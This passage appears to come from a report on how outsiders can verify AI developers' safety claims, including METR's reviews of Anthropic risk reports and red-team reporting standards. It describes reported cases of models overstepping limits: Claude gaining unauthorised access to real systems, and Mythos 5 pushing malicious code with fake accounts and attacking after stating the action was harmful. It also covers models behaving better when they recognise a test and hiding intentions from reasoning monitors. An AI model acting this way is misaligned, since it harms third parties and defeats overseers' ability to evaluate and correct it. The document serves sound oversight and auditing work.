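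The two sides could avoid some of this by approving routine diagnostics before the first run, which might include the length of each model's input text and how often it gave each answer. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the text lengths would have exposed the missing text and the answer counts would have exposed the repeated letter, without revealing any of the stories.

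## What can a trusted third party establish for everyone else?

An enclave can run an agreed program on secret data, but judging whether a clinician graded a conversation fairly takes a qualified person who has read it. A trusted outsider could examine the confidential evidence and publish a verdict. Economists have done a narrow version of this for years, and AI companies have begun to allow a broader one.

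### Certified reproduction in economics

Many economists work with tax returns, payroll records or company accounts that they aren't allowed to share. A French non-profit called cascad (the Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data) checks whether their code produces their published results. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure, which relies on CASD, a French centre where approved researchers can analyse official data over a secure connection but can't download it.

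1. The author sends cascad the paper, the code, and a description of the data and software.
2. CASD sets up a copy of the author's working environment, with the same data and programs.
3. A cascad reviewer with permission to use the data runs the code there.
4. The reviewer compares the output with the tables and figures in the paper and writes a report.
5. cascad issues a certificate, which the author can send to a journal.

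The certificate confirms only that this code, run on this data, gives these results. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the data is accurate or the method suits the question. If the author accidentally counted pensioners as unemployed, the rerun would repeat the error and the paper would still get its certificate.

Some journals do similar checks themselves. The American Economic Association appointed its first data editor in 2018, and the editor's team now checks data and code before the association's journals give a paper final acceptance. When the team can't get access to confidential data, it can ask a researcher who already has access to run the code and report back.

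Even this narrow check finds a lot of problems. For *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (2024), Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues examined more than 1,000 results from 168 research teams who had all worked on the same data. Rerunning the teams' own code gave exactly the same result only 52% of the time. (It is a coincidence that this matches OpenAI's figure.)

OpenAI's self-harm result would be easy for such a service to check. A reviewer could use the 630 grades and the code at OpenAI's office to confirm the 52% figure in an afternoon. With OpenAI's permission, the certificate could also include each model's unpublished failure rate.

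In the French arrangement, the statistics office that owns the data usually has no stake in what an economist finds. This advantage would be harder to copy, because OpenAI owns the conversations, chose the test and sells the model. It therefore has an interest in the outcome and also decides who gets access.

### METR's first review of a risk report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models. Since 2025, it has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR judges whether the evidence supports that conclusion, so its reviews provide much more than a certificate would.

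The earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dealt with the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic had judged this risk to be very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft report, both in full and with the planned redactions. It also shared a critical review by its own staff, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its danger threshold for autonomy. METR could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel. It could also talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early version of the model.

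METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of things that had to be true for METR's analysis to hold. These included that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each item and explain why. METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to show them to its own employees, some of whom might notice errors.

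Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may simply learn to stop writing them down, which would make monitoring its reasoning less useful.

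METR also wanted to test the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. One interview is weak evidence, because if one employee in five knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one randomly chosen employee would have a 20% chance of exposing it. Ten such interviews would have an 89% chance. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had effectively used to train Opus 4 than earlier models.

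The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its model generations differ, and the state of its internal research. METR assessed the redactions' scope, the reasons for them, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but the figure stayed private.

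METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some. The main remaining disagreement was over whether Opus 4 might reason in misaligned ways "instinctively", without this showing up in the tests. METR thought this was unlikely in such a limited model, but the possibility slightly lowered its confidence.

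### When the conclusion holds but the evidence doesn't

In March 2026, METR reviewed a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again read the unredacted text and other internal material. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found some of the reasoning less convincing. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and METR thought this could have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so it might have missed more. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that anyone could have weighed.

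The review published in May was more critical. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model, that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

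METR decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

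Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would misrepresent this review. A verifier of a claim like OpenAI's should likewise assess separately whether the 630 responses support the 52% figure and whether GPT-5 handles these conversations better than GPT-4o. After using both models, a clinician might be convinced that GPT-5 is better but still find the study poor.

The May review also shows why counting redactions is a bad measure of secrecy. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, and only summarised the survey's results. METR did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

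For both Opus 4.6 reports, METR published one review of the version it first received and another that accounted for Anthropic's changes. It directs readers to the first. Otherwise, a company could fix its mistakes during the review, and the public would never learn that an outsider had to find them.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A much larger study followed in the autumn, measuring how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. It is a good example of what deep access involves, though its question was not about alignment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and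 the use of AI.

METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released and forecasts for a future one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling this access "unprecedented". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR worked from records and from what people told it.

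METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed.

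METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted rows below follow Bot Mutiny's summary of that table, and the others list evidence that METR published.

| Evidence | Could METR discuss it? |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's combined score across many benchmarks | Yes |
| Some researchers' accounts of how AI had changed their work | Yes |
| Informal polls of staff on how much faster AI made them | Yes |
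| Key intermediate measures | No |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods) | No |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | No |

The benchmark score is the strongest evidence that the public can see. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this range reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

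If the figure were 1.1, there would be hardly any speed-up to explain. To rule that out, readers have to trust that the hidden evidence contradicts it, because the staff polls help little. Employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still spend days waiting for a training run.

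Besides the redactions, the review was limited by Anthropic's decision, midway through, to drop a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, though outsiders cannot tell whether it expected an awkward one. METR could at least tell readers that the check had been planned and then cancelled, which they would not otherwise have known.

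### What Anthropic told METR and what it told the public

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above 2 "plausible".

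METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was therefore accurate for that indicator, but a reader could just as easily take it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed that threshold.

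A reviewer at OpenAI could do the same for the self-harm study. The reviewer could tell readers whether GPT-4o had failed half the time or one time in ten, and whether "52% fewer" was a fair summary, without publishing any conversations. If OpenAI did not let the reviewer publish the rate, a statement like "the old model failed more often than most readers would guess" would still be useful.

### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

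METR's agreements with companies have varied a good deal, even within the same few weeks.

| METR's work | The companies' control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic checked the text under a non-disclosure agreement | No changes |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
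| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, 5 November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | It redacted most of the most informative evidence |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026, with four companies | Companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose | They had no editorial control |

The October 2026 review came with the broadest veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They say none of their conclusions changed when Anthropic reviewed the text. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote a private report for each company before the public one.

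For the November assessment, METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. Without that right, the report could have looked complete. Readers would then have assumed the benchmark scores were METR's main evidence and might have found its conclusion overconfident.

Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team wider access, similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. It can't block a risk analysis altogether, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限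 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Whether a company can veto a review or only redact it matters because readers may never learn that a vetoed review existed, but they can see that something is missing from a redacted one and ask about it.

A company can also influence its reviewers by paying them. Financial auditors, for example, have a reason to please the companies that choose and pay them. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it did get free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR relies on donations, and it says on its donation page that it does not accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to be short of money.

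Personal ties are harder to avoid, since evaluators and AI companies hire from the same small group of people. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company being evaluated.

The last safeguard protects the company. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the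 company's own machines, as the six METR staff now do, should leave fewer secrets stored elsewhere for attackers to steal.

### Levels of assurance

"Independent experts reviewed the model" could mean a week of reading or a year of unrestricted access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers distinguish such reviews.

| Level | What it involves | Is it feasible? |
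|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the company | Yes; roughly the best current practice when the paper appeared |
| AAL-2 | Deeper access to internal information, and scrutiny of the organisation as well as its models | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Much less reliance on the company's word, with stronger checks on what it provides | Not yet |
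| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors | Not yet |

METR's 2025 review fits the lowest level, since much of it depended on answers that METR had only one interview to check. The November assessment was closer to AAL-2, because METR saw far more internal data and could ask the people who had produced it to explain it. But Anthropic still decided which requests to grant, so METR might not have found out if Anthropic had kept a second, less flattering set of figures.

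The higher levels will need better tools as well as more access. An auditor who must assume the company might lie needs proof that the tested model is the one in use and that nobody has edited the logs. Commitments and enclaves could supply part of that proof. Brundage runs AVERI, which took part in the Gemini pilot and exists to promote this kind of auditing, so he has an interest in making it look achievable. The paper's claims are fairly modest, though, since it rates half the levels on its scale as not yet achievable.

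AAL-1 would be enough for many of the claims in OpenAI's post. A clinician given the 630 responses, the grading instructions and two weeks could find most honest mistakes. Higher levels are mainly for cases where the company might be hiding something or a mistake would be catastrophic.

### Do readers have good reason to trust the verdict?

METR enters these companies by invitation, and acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Even an honest evaluator in this position might soften some of its wording, or not press for a document that it expects the company to refuse.

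METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic still gave it access for eleven weeks that summer and autumn. In November, METR published a higher estimate of the speed-up than Anthropic had given the public. But this is one company's behaviour over about a year, and Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions. A company with worse results could decline to take part, and there would be no review.

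A favourable verdict can also be less convincing when companies choose which reviews to publish. Suppose 70 of 100 safety claims are true, and a reviewer approves all the true ones and half the false ones. An approved claim then has an 82% chance of being true. Now suppose each company quietly hires three such reviewers, who work independently, and publishes only the most favourable review. About 26 of the 30 false claims will get at least one approval, and the chance that an approved claim is true falls to 73%, only slightly above the 70% chance before any review. Companies could prevent this by announcing each review before it begins.

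In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. An auditor needs a precise claim to verify, and companies don't make precise, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI. There is also no settled way to measure that risk, so outsiders need to see the evidence in order to argue about it and improve the methods.

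This objection is much weaker for some claims than for others. No one disputes how to recount 630 grades, so a trusted person's word on the count is nearly as good as the data. Checking whether those grades reflect good clinical judgement is more like METR's problem. Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists disagreed widely on such answers, so a single clinician's verdict on OpenAI's grades could depend on which clinician OpenAI invited. A panel that published its disagreements would be more informative.

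Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument is stronger for withholding research methods than it would be for withholding clinicians' grades, because a rival could copy a better way of training models but would gain very little from knowing that one clinician marked a reply as undesired.

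Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report at all. He also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. Giving a second evaluator access to the same evidence would be less drastic. If two teams with different funders read the redacted material separately and both arrived at about 2, readers would have less reason to worry about either team's judgement. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

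Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

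Anthropic had good reason to search thoroughly in July, since it was about to publish the result. It still missed transcripts that were found when someone had to assemble a complete set for an outsider. OpenAI might also find problems in its self-harm study just by preparing the files for a reviewer.

### What the law requires

Legal duties could make access depend less on goodwill. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.

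A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign it agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to report how far third parties were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. It does not require an outside audit. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic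 risk, so a regulator who suspected one could ask for the unredacted version.

AI companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (Politico, 2024) reported the following April that most had not yet given the UK's institute that access. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI let it test some models before release. More recently, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic.

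None of these rules would give a psychiatrist access to OpenAI's files. California's law covers catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The European code focuses on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A company that claims 52% fewer bad answers to suicidal users can still decide whether outsiders may check that figure.

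## How can red-team findings be checked when publishing them would do harm?

Red-teamers have no fixed set of responses to read, unlike a clinician checking OpenAI's self-harm result, who has 630. What they find depends on how skilled they are and how long they look. The best proof of a successful attack is a transcript that other people could copy, and it may contain instructions for causing serious harm. Once the developer has retrained the model or added a filter, an outsider who repeats the attack and fails can't tell whether the fix worked or the original report was wrong.

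### What "no serious failures found" is worth

Suppose a certain kind of request gets past a model's safeguards once in 1,000 tries. A team that makes 200 tries will see no failures 82% of the time, while a team that makes 3,000 will see none only 5% of the time. Both teams could truthfully report that they found no serious failures.

The number of testers matters too. If ten people with similar backgrounds each spend a week on a model and none of them breaks it, the success rate among such people could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to people like them, so ten chemistry students who fail provide little evidence about an experienced attacker.

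When a model does the testing, effort also includes computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that evaluators need a lot of it to see what recent models can do in hacking tests, and that raising the limits on it changed how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Testers may therefore get a reassuring result only because they stopped early.

Testers' access also varies. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This is weaker evidence about GPT-5 than about Anthropic's models, because the testers could not read GPT-5's full reasoning and so had less chance of noticing a deliberate mistake that looked ordinary. UK AISI also cautioned that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and that its staff could try only a limited number of scenarios.

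### What developers can safely publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed guidance. It is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, then settled on 28 criteria. These cover the threat being tested, the questions and grading, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the model's results, a comparison such as human performance, and the conclusions. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

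Under the standard, developers should print a sample question and answer, but they can black out most of the text if the details are dangerous. An invented example in the paper hides the pathogen and every laboratory step but keeps the structure of the question, the approximate length of the deleted passages and a note that the question is of about average difficulty. Readers can then judge how demanding the test is without learning how to carry out the procedure.

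If even a redacted version would reveal too much, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. The statement has to address the specific information the developer left out. A general remark that experts reviewed the model would not be enough.

STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for red-teaming, and that a report can meet every criterion even if the test itself was poor. Much of it carries over, though. A red-team report could safely include the following, shown here with invented results:

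| What to publish | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Testers | 12 people, 5 of them with doctorates in microbiology |
| Effort | 480 hours over three weeks |
| Access | The release version, with filters switched off for half the attempts; no access to the model's hidden reasoning |
| Scoring | Two outside biologists judged every answer against a written definition of a serious failure, and agreed on 88% |
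| Success rate | 6 serious failures in 400 attempts (1.5%, with a 95% range of 0.7% to 3.2%) |
| Spread | One tester produced all six |
| Severity | The worst answer would help a graduate student but not an expert |
| Current state | The developer added a filter, and the same testers have tried again |

The range of 0.7% to 3.2% for the success rate assumes that the attempts were independent, but the row on spread shows that one person found every failure. One of the 12 testers succeeded, which gives a 95% range of 0.2% to 38% for similar testers. The per-tester range is more relevant to a developer worried about one determined attacker.

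Publishing how serious a weakness is and how quickly testers found it carries a small risk, because an attacker who learns that a model has a serious weakness that took only a few hours to find has a reason to keep looking. A developer could justify delaying those two details until it has fixed the problem, but the risk doesn't justify withholding the testers' qualifications or the scoring rules.

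### How developers' reports measure up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three auditors had helped write the standard. Two of them scored most of the tests separately, and the group then settled any differences. The auditors also invited the companies to object.

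Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. Individual reports met fewer. On its best-documented test, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. No report printed a sample question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions.

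In fairness, all three reports came out before STREAM. But some of the missing details change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. The new model therefore looked no more capable. When the test's makers later ran both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The o3 report named the format but did not explain that it might hide an improvement.

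Reed and colleagues excluded red-teaming from their audit. Developers can probably omit even more when reporting red-teaming than when reporting benchmarks, because a benchmark has a known number of questions.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Even a complete report leaves readers relying on the company's own testers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic instead each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies temporarily relaxed some external safeguards for the tests.

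Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to help people do harm (Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*). It concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but it found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse (PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*).

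VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. Each company used its own tests, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone and counts as a replication of the broad claim. Neither company reran the other's original tests, so the exchange did not confirm any number that either had already published.

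Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a rival's models, so its favourable verdict on o3 is more believable. But if it had built some of its tests around failures in its own models, those tests would have favoured OpenAI's. Two companies that expect to test each other again also have a reason to soften their criticism.

### Two analyses of the July 2026 incident

A year later, Anthropic and UK AISI both studied the same serious failure. UK AISI had been testing the hacking abilities of models that had internet access, with some safety filters turned off. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Some of the models had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. A person rejected the code, and investigators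 found no real-world harm.

A red-team report that gives only an overall failure rate can hide its most important result, such as a large difference between models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports them in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 alone. If those 43 runs are among the 122, the failure rate was 8% overall, 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the other models.

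Anthropic and UK AISI published their analyses on 23 October. A few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted versions. Anthropic examined the worst transcript and the eight others in which Mythos 5 had overstepped. UK AISI concentrated on the worst one, but also tested eight recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated scenarios, with access to each model's full reasoning. UK AISI could not explain why Mythos 5's training had failed to prevent the behaviour, because that required detailed knowledge of how Anthropic trained the model.

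*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes UK AISI's main experiment, which recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. The researchers then added evidence to the model's notes that the project's maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was not allowed. But it went on attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% range of about 4% to 30%).

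Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked after stating that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. With either wording, an outsider who could only question Mythos 5 would have judged it far too favorably.

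XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both analyses found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may partly explain the better behaviour of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

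UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent. But the two teams worked closely and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that had no contact. Both also had a stake in the findings, since Anthropic had built the model and UK AISI had left the internet connection on. UK AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for a third review.

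The findings were already becoming outdated when they appeared. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by September, and in Anthropic's own simulations that model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

### Government testers and voluntary access

Government institutes can often see more than other outsiders. UK AISI reports in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did similar work with both companies. Ticong adds that Anthropic supplied models at several stages of development and data from the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Testers who know how a safeguard works can target its likely weak points, so if they fail to break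 it, that is stronger evidence that it works than a failure by testers without that knowledge. They can also report problems in time for the developer to fix them before release.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the result, with a technical report, as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The institute found more unauthorised activity than in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The testers had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts. Measuring how much of it the filters stop would take another test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers who test only with the safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone had found a way around them.

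This access depends on the companies' consent. Ticong, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Only selected American organisations could use the model at the time, but UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 under the same restriction. UK AISI included Mythos 5.1 in its October analysis, too late for its findings to change what Anthropic released.

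Companies' written policies promise outsiders little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria:

| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | The other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third parties can replicate tests of the model's abilities | 50% | 25% | Lower than OpenAI |
| Third parties can replicate stress tests of the safeguards | 50% | 25% | 0–10% |
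| Outside evaluators can report without interference | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first-row scores for Anthropic and OpenAI reflect voluntary arrangements. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and companies can do better in practice, as some of METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows. But none of the 12 policies guarantees that testers can publish embarrassing results.

None of the policies sets a measurable limit for safeguards either, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. An outside team that measured 1.5% would have no agreed standard for calling that a failure.

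### Disclosing a weakness in stages

Software security has a long-established way to publish dangerous findings. Someone who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker privately and agrees on a date for publication, which gives the maker time to fix it. In 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this could work for AI safeguards. Adapted to a red-team finding, the process might look like this:

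1. The tester reports the finding privately to the developer and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the transcripts.
2. The two agree on a deadline.
3. The tester publishes a short summary with the type of harm, its severity and the effort involved, but no method.
4. The developer fixes the problem, and the tester tries again.
5. The tester publishes as much of the remaining detail as is safe. A trusted body keeps the rest.

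The disclosures about the July incident came in stages too. UK AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after noticing the problem, and fuller analyses followed in October. The unredacted transcripts are still restricted.

A fix to a model is harder to confirm than a fix to ordinary software. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, but a developer who trains a model to refuse known attacks may leave it open to similar ones. The tester can check for this by holding some attacks back. Suppose a team finds 40 attacks that work and gives the developer 30. After the fix, none of the 30 works, but 6 of the other 10 still do. Testing only the 30 would make the fix look complete, although it does not reliably stop attacks the developer hasn't seen.

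Holding attacks back also leaves users exposed to them for longer. If a weakness is severe, the tester should hand over the remaining attacks as soon as the first retest is finished, and find new ones for any later test.

The same attack may work on other companies' models, so the tester has to warn those companies before publishing anything specific. A model with public weights is the hardest case because its developer can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The details of a serious weakness in such a model may never become safe to publish.
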